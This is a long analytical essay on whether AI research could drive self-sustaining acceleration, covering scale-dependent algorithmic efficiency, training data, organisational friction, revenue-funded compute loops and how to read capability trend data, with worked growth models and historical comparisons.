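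The experiments so far had used very little compute, so Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the inventions save more compute at larger scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better level, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

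A change in how laboratories divide their compute had a similar effect. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger, with a smaller increase in training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the older one wastes more and more compute as models grow.

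Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Inventions that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All of these together | About 3,360-fold |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of this total, measured in powers of ten. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Progress was far slower for small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 training operations, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, while Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times as efficient in ten years.

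Some of the measured growth in efficiency could come from the growing benefit of one old idea as companies buy more chips, rather than from new ideas. Suppose a laboratory stops inventing anything and trains the same type of Transformer every year with more compute. An analyst who compares each model with an LSTM would find that efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. An analyst who compares the same models with an earlier Transformer that differs only by a fixed improvement would find no growth.

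The result depends on a very long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to models trained with about 10^22. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25 percent either way, the two changes still supplied most of the gain. Their study stops at inventions from 2023, before training in reasoning became a major source of progress, so it is better evidence about the long trend than about 2025 and 2026.

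### Why better algorithms might not be enough

If efficiency gains depend on scale, then automating research may not be enough to keep AI improving on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability, C, equals algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. They replace it with:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and after that, the laboratory needs more compute to benefit from them. The numbers in this example are invented:

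| | A | T | Usual model, A × T | Extreme model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Automated research improves algorithms a hundredfold | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| The laboratory then gets ten times the compute | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the extreme model, the hundredfold improvement in algorithms has no effect on capability until the new chips arrive, when capability rises a hundredfold at once. This jump requires both the algorithms and the chips, though an observer might credit only one of them.

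Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed supply, although academic laboratories do this to some extent. If new chips stopped arriving, people or AI systems could start looking for such algorithms. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research follows incentives.

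This reply shows that the historical pattern need not continue, but not that enough good small-scale methods exist. Gundlach and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, since a method that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. A shortage of compute could therefore keep researchers from finding such methods as well as from using them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithmic progress could produce a rapid takeoff with total compute held constant. Under that condition, a laboratory could still do a larger final training run by moving chips from experiments. If final training used 10 percent of the total, as the estimate for OpenAI suggests, the run could become up to ten times as large. The full tenfold increase would leave no chips for experiments, and the laboratory could make it only once.

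### Data as a hidden input

Much of the gain that analysts attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues this from experience in the field. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all the difference to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers used a larger collection with many artificial math problems, coding exercises and questions similar to those in benchmarks.

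People supply much of this data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and Millidge believes most of that revenue came from large AI laboratories. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show how they would answer them. It also pays for practice environments, such as copies of popular websites where a model can learn to book a room or buy a product.

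Millidge suggested testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a very similar experiment. They combined public training recipes and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

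These results support Millidge for small models, but the balance may differ at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also argue that model research mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because it kept them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment with small models does not capture that benefit. Together, the two improvements raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

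Gundlach and colleagues credit better data with a factor of at most about three, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Patel and Han's result. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, while Patel and Han measured how well it answers questions. The benefit of better data is more likely to show up in the second kind of test, as the forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* points out. In both studies, changes to the model itself brought only modest savings at small scale.

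It is less clear that progress from data must come from outside AI. Most of the improvements Patel and Han tested came from better ways of selecting pages from the same public web archive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested to them that automated researchers could do much of this work by trying different selections and measuring the results. But selection uses up a finite stock of text. To get beyond it, laboratories need more data from people or useful data from models.

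*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes the disagreement over whether a shortage of data will slow AI progress. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, says the supply of human experts limits how fast his company can build practice environments for AI companies. To train models to resist attacks, for example, it needs people who are very good at attacking them, and there are few to hire. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory or choose a good research direction is unwritten. Reed expects that even if every worker at a chipmaker wore a camera, collecting the recordings and learning to use them would add years to a takeoff.

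Tom Davidson expects AI to overcome this obstacle by learning more from each example. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed, which means that much more efficient learning must be possible. The need for data could therefore fall greatly, but the example doesn't show how soon researchers will find a way to achieve this, or whether AI could find one without first having the data that Reed describes.

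### Friction inside research organizations

Even with plenty of data, a laboratory that adds AI labor may not make proportionally more progress, as AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress in the short term. But Lambert thinks friction weakens each round of self-improvement, and expects progress over the next few years to look "more linear than exponential".

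Some of the friction comes from the difference between improving one number and improving a whole model. An AI agent can run hundreds of small experiments to reduce a model's prediction error, but a leading model also has to be reliable, pleasant to use and good at thousands of tasks, and a change that helps with one can harm another. Lambert recalls the enthusiasm around 2020 for AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but AutoML never changed Lambert's work much.

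Running more agents at once also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can get a great deal from three or four AI assistants, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job gets when computers work on parts of it at the same time. If a tenth of the job has to be done in sequence, adding workers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

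Some experimental evidence supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer as spending rose.

Money and office politics are another limit. Research leaders decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts that any company would let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision. This limit would remain even if AI became better at research than people, although a company that saw large gains from loosening it would have a strong reason to do so.

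Lambert's argument is strongest while people still direct the research. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, from April 2025, Lambert argued that machine learning depends on an intuition that comes from handling data, and that AI systems lacked this intuition. A reader replied in the comments that forecasts of an explosion concern AI that beats people at the whole job, including the messy parts. The gap in judgment has narrowed since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's models in 2025.

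The forecast of linear progress is also hard to test, because progress that is linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be exponential if measured by compute or efficiency.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly and so determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, even if AI designs a new drug in a day, the drug still needs clinical trials. This claim is mainly about the effects of AI, and capabilities could accelerate even if it is right.

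Kapoor and colleagues' evidence on research tasks bears more directly on self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The test covered only the agents of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues, who take recursive self-improvement seriously, plan to repeat it with newer models.

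### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against this view would be a laboratory whose efficiency kept rising quickly while its staff, chips and purchases of data stayed the same. Analysts would have to compare its models with a recent design trained at the same scale, since a comparison with an LSTM could show growth without any new ideas. They would also have to exclude gains from copying a larger model. The rise would need to continue through several doublings, because new AI tools could produce only a brief burst of progress.

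Ho reports that AI capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This counts against a narrow version of the view, in which larger training runs set the pace. Better data would explain the improvement more easily, and laboratories were also hiring more people and buying more chips for experiments. No leading laboratory has yet held all these inputs steady, which would be the hardest test of the broader version.

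## The view that AI pays for its own inputs through the economy

Chips, staff and data count as outside inputs because a laboratory has to buy them. But when the money comes from selling AI, how much the laboratory can buy depends on what its AI can do. Some economists therefore argue that AI progress could accelerate even if better software alone is not enough, because revenue from AI would also pay for chips.

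### How the loop runs

Suppose a laboratory releases a better model and customers pay more to use it. The laboratory spends the income on chips, data and staff. Some of the chips train a larger model, which raises capability directly. Others run experiments and AI systems that do research, which raise algorithmic efficiency. The next model is better for both reasons, and it earns more.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that money spent on training compute or data forms a complete feedback loop without any change in algorithms. Capability could accelerate even if models never contributed an idea to their successors, as long as each model earned enough to pay for a sufficiently larger one.

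AI can also improve chips. A model that helps engineers design a faster chip, or helps a factory produce fewer defective ones, gives the laboratory more computing power for the same money. Davidson's estimates of the returns to research are much higher for hardware than for software, which favors this route. But it is slower, because someone has to manufacture and install the new chips, whereas a laboratory can copy a better algorithm onto all its existing chips almost at once.

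### Machines that pay for more machines

The economic argument owes much to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), in which Aghion, Jones and Jones asked what happens when machines take over the production of goods, the production of ideas, or both. In their first example, machines produce all the goods, and the economy invests part of its output in building more machines:

growth rate of output = g + s × A − δ

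Here g is the yearly improvement in technology, s is the share of output invested, A is the output of each unit of machinery, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machinery wears out each year. If A is 0.3, output grows by 3 percent a year. Once A has doubled to 0.6, output grows by 9 percent a year. Growth keeps speeding up even though technology still improves by only 2 percent a year.

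In another example, people produce the goods and machines do all the research. If the number of machines were fixed, growth would accelerate only if each doubling of technology more than doubled the absolute improvement made each year. But better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines. With that loop included, technology becomes infinite in finite time even if existing ideas make new ones only slightly easier to find. If existing ideas make new ones harder to find, growth still slows down. Aghion and colleagues think this is possible even with AI doing the research. They compare the search for ideas to fishing in a pond, where AI might catch fish better than people do but would not increase the number of fish.

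### How two weak loops can add up

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to an economy with several fields of research, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could do so alone.

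In a hypothetical example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 percent improvement in either sector raises that sector's yearly absolute improvement by 0.7 percent and the other's by 0.4 percent. A sector's growth rate stays steady only if its yearly absolute improvement doubles each time its technology doubles.

| | Yearly absolute improvement in software | Growth rate of software |
|---|---|---|
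| Software doubles and chips stay the same | up 62 percent | down 19 percent |
| Chips double and software stays the same | up 32 percent | up 32 percent |
| Both double | up 114 percent | up 7 percent |

The results for chips are the same with the roles reversed. Either sector would slow down if it advanced alone, but together they accelerate. If each sector's effect on the other were half as large, 0.2 percent instead of 0.4, both growth rates would fall by about 7 percent with each doubling.

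With two sectors, growth accelerates if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of the amounts by which each sector's effect on itself falls short of 1. In the example, 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16, which exceeds 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Each sector has to help the other, because if either effect is zero, so is the product. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues arrange all the effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of the feedback. Growth accelerates if that number is greater than 1.

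Aghion and colleagues derived the two-sector rule for machines and ideas and used it to show that growth could explode before machines can do every task. But their result assumes that machines can partly make up for a shortage of people. If the remaining human tasks are essential and nothing can substitute for them, those tasks hold growth back until machines can do them too. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

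A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years if software research is fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is automated. The 5 percent matters because a sector close to the threshold needs only a small boost from other sectors to accelerate. If software's effect on itself were 0.95 and that of chips 0.3, an effect of 0.2 by each on the other would be enough for both to accelerate. The result therefore depends heavily on how strong the software loop already is. The six years begin only once software research is fully automated.

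### The condition for AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds two economic terms to AI's direct contribution to research. It uses these elasticities, here with invented values:

- *m* is the effect of capability on income (0.25).
- *t* is the combined effect of training compute and data on capability (1).
- *a* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability (1).
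- *c* is the effect of capability on algorithmic improvements (0.3).
- *e* is the combined effect on algorithmic improvements of experimental compute and of the computing power that runs AI researchers (0.5).
- *s* is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on further improvements (0.5).

| Source of feedback | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI does better research | a × c / (1 − s) | 0.6 |
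| Income pays for training compute and data | m × t | 0.25 |
| Income pays for experiments and AI researchers | m × a × e / (1 − s) | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. In this example, the research loop is too weak to do this alone, but the economic loops bring the total above 1. If m were below 0.2, the total would be below 1.

Nobody has good estimates of m for a single company or a whole economy. The formula also assumes that 1 percent more income adds 1 percent more chips each year. A single company can come close to this by outbidding its rivals, but the whole industry cannot if factories are producing as many chips as they can.

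### What AI earned in 2026

Anthropic's accounts show how far the loop has developed at one company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of it came from charging for the text and other data that its models process, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026), so revenue rises directly with use.

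By late 2026, revenue from customers covered about 97 percent of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating expenses, although those expenses leave out some spending on long-lived equipment. A year and a half earlier, this loop could fairly have been called a plan for the future.

Anthropic's future chips depend much more on expectations. Nolan reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. At that quarter's revenue, Anthropic would need 13 years to earn this much, even if it had no other costs. It can meet these commitments only if its revenue grows much more or investors provide the money.

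Revenue has been growing fast enough to make such plans conceivable. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. The faster rate came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd warned that Anthropic might slow to the industry's pace once it had less market share left to win. Its quarterly growth did slow, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which would still be almost fivefold over a year.

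Much of the money for chips comes from larger technology companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year. All four had large businesses before the AI boom, and they can pay for chips with profits from advertising, retail or software whether or not AI earns anything. This part of the funding still comes largely from outside AI.

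### When money cannot buy more chips

A new chip factory takes years to build, so extra income can raise the price of computing power long before it raises the supply. Todd reports that the price had been falling by about 30 percent a year, then rose by 30 percent in four months around the start of 2026. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd doubted that this could last, partly because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

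Later figures also show that companies have money for more computing capacity than suppliers can deliver on time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes Anthropic's loss to computing power bought on short contracts, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term capacity. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. High prices encourage companies to build more factories and data centers, so the loop can still work over several years. Over a few months, however, the extra chips one laboratory buys may just be chips that would otherwise have gone to another.

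The size of the economy sets a longer-term limit. If the four companies' investment kept growing by 84 percent a year, it would pass $100 trillion in about eight years, which is nearly the world's current yearly output. Long before then, spending on AI could grow only about as fast as the economy. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year and computing power became 30 percent cheaper each year, the amount companies could buy would grow by about 47 percent a year. That would be a severe slowdown, since the world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

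AI could escape this limit by making the economy grow much faster, but there is little sign of that so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. The executives may underestimate the technology, but even several times that figure would be far too small to pay for continued growth in chips at the recent rate.

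AI companies could also collect more of the value they already create. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The amounts implied benefits well above the companies' revenue. Higher prices could turn some of this value into income without any increase in GDP. That would postpone the limit, but only until companies had collected most of the value.

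Faster progress in computing also doesn't guarantee faster growth elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. When production needs many different things, growth depends on the essential ones that are hardest to improve. For instance, AI might design a far better power plant, but the laws of thermodynamics would still limit how much electricity the plant could get from its fuel.

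### Telling earnings from investors' hopes

Revenue figures can make AI look more self-financing than it is. When a laboratory rents chips with investors' money, the cloud company that owns the chips records the payment as AI revenue. The laboratory's own customers may include start-ups that are also spending investors' money. A better measure would count only what customers outside the AI industry, such as hospitals and insurers, pay from their ordinary income, and compare that with the full cost of the industry's chips, including those bought for future use.

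A long fall in investors' confidence would provide a more direct test. If AI companies kept buying chips at the same pace with money from customers, the loop would be financing itself. If they bought fewer chips while their models kept improving and customers kept paying, then much of the growth had been financed by money from investors betting on future growth.

Some investment falls between these cases, because it responds to a better model that has not yet earned anything. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how a laboratory's cost of raising money changes as its models improve. If better models reliably made funding cheaper, capability would be increasing investment even before profits arrived. But this loop can stop suddenly, since it depends on investors continuing to expect profits.

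## What each source of progress would look like in trend data

All three views predict that AI will keep improving as long as the supply of people, chips and money keeps growing. They disagree about what causes the improvement, and so about what would happen if that growth stopped. The most widely available evidence is charts of capability over time, but these show only the combined effect of everything that went into the models.

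### Two causes with nearly the same slope

Suppose that a model's score on a capability index depends only on algorithmic efficiency and training compute:

index = 6.5 × ln(efficiency × compute)

The natural logarithm, ln, turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition. The factor of 6.5 matches Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the ECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The other numbers in this example are invented, but the ordinary year is close to the historical estimates.

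| | Growth in efficiency | Growth in compute | Growth in their product | Gain in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 3-fold | 4-fold | 12-fold | 16.2 points |
| The laboratory buys more chips | 3-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold | 22.1 points |
| AI speeds up research | 9-fold | 4-fold | 36-fold | 23.3 points |

The extra chips and the help from AI give slopes that differ by only 1.2 points a year, about the gap between the successive versions Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody could tell from the chart alone which had happened. The line with AI's help would also be the same if human researchers had raised efficiency growth to ninefold without AI.

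In this example, research must speed up by more than the slope does, because compute supplies more than half of the ordinary gain. In the last row, AI's help doubles the growth rate of efficiency, which now triples twice a year instead of once, but the index rises only 44 percent faster. To double the slope while compute still quadruples, the product would have to grow 144-fold a year, so efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. That is about 3.3 times the ordinary growth rate, since ln 36 is about 3.3 times ln 3.

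### Five patterns

The next table shows how many points the index gains in each of several years. It uses the equation for research from Jones's growth theory, with λ and β both set to 0.5, so the returns to research, r, equal 1. Outside inputs to research triple every year, and training compute quadruples.

| Source of progress | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
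| Steady growth in outside inputs | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Human-made method that quadruples efficiency once | 25.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Human-made method that raises efficiency growth to ninefold a year | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| AI help that quadruples research effort and then stays the same | 20.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Growing AI help with a loop gain of 0.5 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 22.2 | 23.3 |
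| Growing AI help with a loop gain of 1.1 | 18.9 | 28.1 | 50.7 | 147.5 | Infinite | |

*Steady growth in outside inputs* gives a straight line, while constant staff and chips would make the line bend downward.

*A new human-made method* can add a jump, a steeper slope or both. A better way to train every model raises the index once. A method that opens a new direction for research or spending can steepen the slope for as long as that direction lasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step, for example, brought both a jump and a steeper slope.

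*A fixed amount of AI help* speeds up progress temporarily. If a coding assistant multiplies a laboratory's research effort by four and then never improves, the laboratory finds ideas faster at first, but it also reaches the harder ones sooner, and the slope returns to 16.2 points a year. The laboratory stays about 9 points ahead of one that never had the assistant.

*Growing AI help below the threshold* permanently raises the slope, as long as outside inputs keep growing. A loop gain of 0.5 means that each 1 percent rise in efficiency brings enough extra AI research to sustain a further 0.5 percent rise. The slope increases for several years, then settles at 23.3 points, the same slope produced by the human-made method that raises efficiency growth to ninefold.

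*Growing AI help above the threshold* makes the slope rise without limit, even if outside inputs stop growing, though no real system would follow the equation forever. In the first year, the index gains less than 2 points more than it does with a loop gain of 0.5. An upward bend is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because feedback below the threshold can also bend the curve upward for years.

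Real data are much noisier than these tables. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. Some curves were straight, some had a break, and one went to infinity on a definite date. For three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. But on each measure, several curves that bend upward also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

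The choice of data points can also create a bend. If a laboratory releases small upgrades more often, a chart with one point per release may seem to show faster progress. Epoch AI tested for this by also drawing lines between record-setting models and reading off a value for every day, and reached the same broad conclusions.

One large training run can also look like the start of a new trend. Todd suggests this might explain a jump in benchmark results in early 2026, which might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue. In the example, a laboratory that increases compute tenfold in one year instead of fourfold gains 6 extra points. The slope returns to normal the next year unless the laboratory increases compute tenfold again.

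### How feedback amplifies outside inputs

The long-run slope with a loop gain of 0.5 comes from a simple calculation. The definition of r gives the long-run relationship:

efficiency growth = r × research effort growth

Research effort grows for two reasons. Outside inputs add growth at a rate g, and better AI adds some more. If each 1 percent rise in efficiency raises research effort by h percent, then:

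research effort growth = g + h × efficiency growth

Substituting this into the first equation puts efficiency growth on both sides:

efficiency growth = r × g + r × h × efficiency growth

The product r × h is the loop gain. Solving for efficiency growth gives:

efficiency growth = r × g / (1 − loop gain)

With r at 1 and a loop gain of 0.5, efficiency grows twice as fast as it would from outside inputs alone. Each unit of growth from outside inputs adds half a unit through better AI, which in turn adds a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two units. In the example, efficiency therefore grows ninefold instead of threefold.

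Without the feedback, efficiency would grow at r × g, so by the formula, the share of efficiency growth that depends on AI equals the loop gain. If the loop gain is 0.5, AI accounts for half of the growth. If it is 0.9, AI accounts for 90 percent, and efficiency grows ten times as fast as it would without the feedback. In both cases, growth is still proportional to g, the growth in outside inputs, so if g falls to zero, long-run efficiency growth does too.

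AI could therefore account for most of the slope of a progress trend even if progress still depends on next year's hiring and chips. Burtsev gives a numerical example of how much feedback can speed up progress while staying below the threshold at which it would sustain itself. In the example, feedback brings an assumed level of general human-like ability forward by about 3 years, from 24 years away to 21, and a much higher level forward by 22 years, from 96 to 74. These dates come from chosen parameters and are not forecasts.

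Doubling the slope of the whole index requires a loop gain of about 0.69 if AI's help depends only on efficiency. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI's help depends on capability, which also rises with training compute. More compute then improves the next model directly and also makes AI a better researcher. With a loop gain of 0.5, quadrupling compute each year doubles research effort, so the effective growth in outside inputs is sixfold a year instead of threefold. The feedback turns this into 36-fold growth in efficiency, exactly enough to double the slope. Growth in compute, an outside input, can therefore increase what looks like AI's own contribution.

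### What happens when the inputs stop growing

A chart becomes much more informative if outside inputs stop growing. The next table continues the example for three laboratories whose staff and chips stay constant from a certain date. Up to that date, the laboratory without AI feedback has been tripling its efficiency each year. In the other two, efficiency is growing at a rate of ninefold a year on that date.

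| | No AI feedback | Loop gain 0.5 | Loop gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope just before the inputs stop, in points a year | 16.2 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Gain in the first year afterward | 5.7 | 11.4 | 15.1 |
| Second year | 3.9 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| Third year | 3.0 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Fourth year | 2.5 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| Fifth year | 2.1 | 4.1 | 28.4 |

With a loop gain of 0.5, the index gains twice as much each year as it would without feedback, but its growth fades at the same proportional rate. AI speeds up the laboratory both before and after the inputs stop, but the laboratory still slows down.

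Progress slows sharply at first even with a loop gain of 1.1, because the 9 points a year that came from growth in training compute disappear at once. The laboratory takes about four years to return to its old slope. An observer who expected self-sustaining progress to continue at the same pace would wrongly rule it out after the first year. A slope that starts rising again while the inputs remain flat would be a sign of self-sustaining progress.

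### A feedback loop that weakened

World population provides a much longer record of feedback. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models population from one million BC to 1990. More people meant more potential inventors, and better technology allowed the land to support more people. If each person is equally likely to invent something, and technology limits population, the percentage growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, so population would grow faster than exponentially.

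The estimates fit this prediction well for most of history:

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1–200 | 170 million | 0.06 percent |
| 1650–1700 | 545 million | 0.23 percent |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58 percent |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.83 percent |
| 1950–1960 | 2.5 billion | 1.8 percent |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0 percent |
| 1970–1980 | 3.7 billion | 1.9 percent |
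| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8 percent |

In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. By that rule, the population in 1980 should have grown by about 2.3 percent a year, but it grew by only 1.8 percent.

Kremer argues that improving technology eventually raised incomes faster than it raised population. Higher income leads to more surviving children when people are poor, but at high incomes people tend to have fewer children, partly because time spent raising them costs more in lost wages. Technology kept improving, but population, an input to that progress, no longer responded to it as it had for thousands of years.

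This change was hard to detect from the numbers alone. Kremer's main statistical test found little evidence of a break in 1970, although a version that weighted the data differently did find one. Kremer relied on the theory about income to argue that the slowdown differed from earlier interruptions, such as the Black Death.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated the same pattern in 1960. Their curve, fitted to 24 historical population estimates, reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the equation had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological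 or ecological limits to intervene.

The formula nevertheless remained accurate until the 1990s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), even though the growth rate in Kremer's data had stopped rising in the 1960s. Someone who tracked only total population would have noticed the change decades late, because the total reflects all past growth and so responds slowly to a new growth rate. Tracking the level of a capability index instead of its slope has the same weakness.

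The population record is equally consistent with another explanation, that technology accelerated by itself and population followed. To separate the two explanations, Kremer compared regions that lost contact with one another when rising seas covered the land bridges around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by land area, and so roughly by initial population. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Four regions are a small sample, but comparing them provides evidence that a single curve could not.

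### How the choice of scale changes the shape

Exponential progress can also look like a straight line on scales other than the ECI. Toby Ord gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard scale for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the programs' odds have improved exponentially. Whether progress in chess looks linear therefore depends on the rating system as well as on the programs.

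Other scales can make a straight line look like an explosion. If a system succeeds at 97 percent of its tasks in one year, then 98, 99 and 100 percent in the following years, its success rate rises in a straight line, but its average number of tasks per failure goes from 33 to 50 to 100 to infinity. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar to tasks per failure. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. Such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

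If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, so taking a logarithm cannot hide that kind of growth. But real data contain only finite growth, and a finite acceleration can disappear when the scale changes. A scale is therefore most useful here if its units have a stable meaning in terms of inputs. The ECI has come close to this so far, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, its relationship with the logarithm of training compute has looked nearly linear over many orders of magnitude.

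The estimated loop gain does not depend on which capability scale researchers use, as long as they use the same one throughout. Suppose they rescale capability so that a given efficiency gain produces twice the percentage gain in capability. Each 1% gain in capability then adds half as much to research effort, so the product of the two effects stays the same.

### What delays hide

AI takes time to improve its successor because researchers have to develop a method, test it, train a new model with it, and put that model to work. Ord compares this process to the squeal that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Some of the steps in AI development take months or years.

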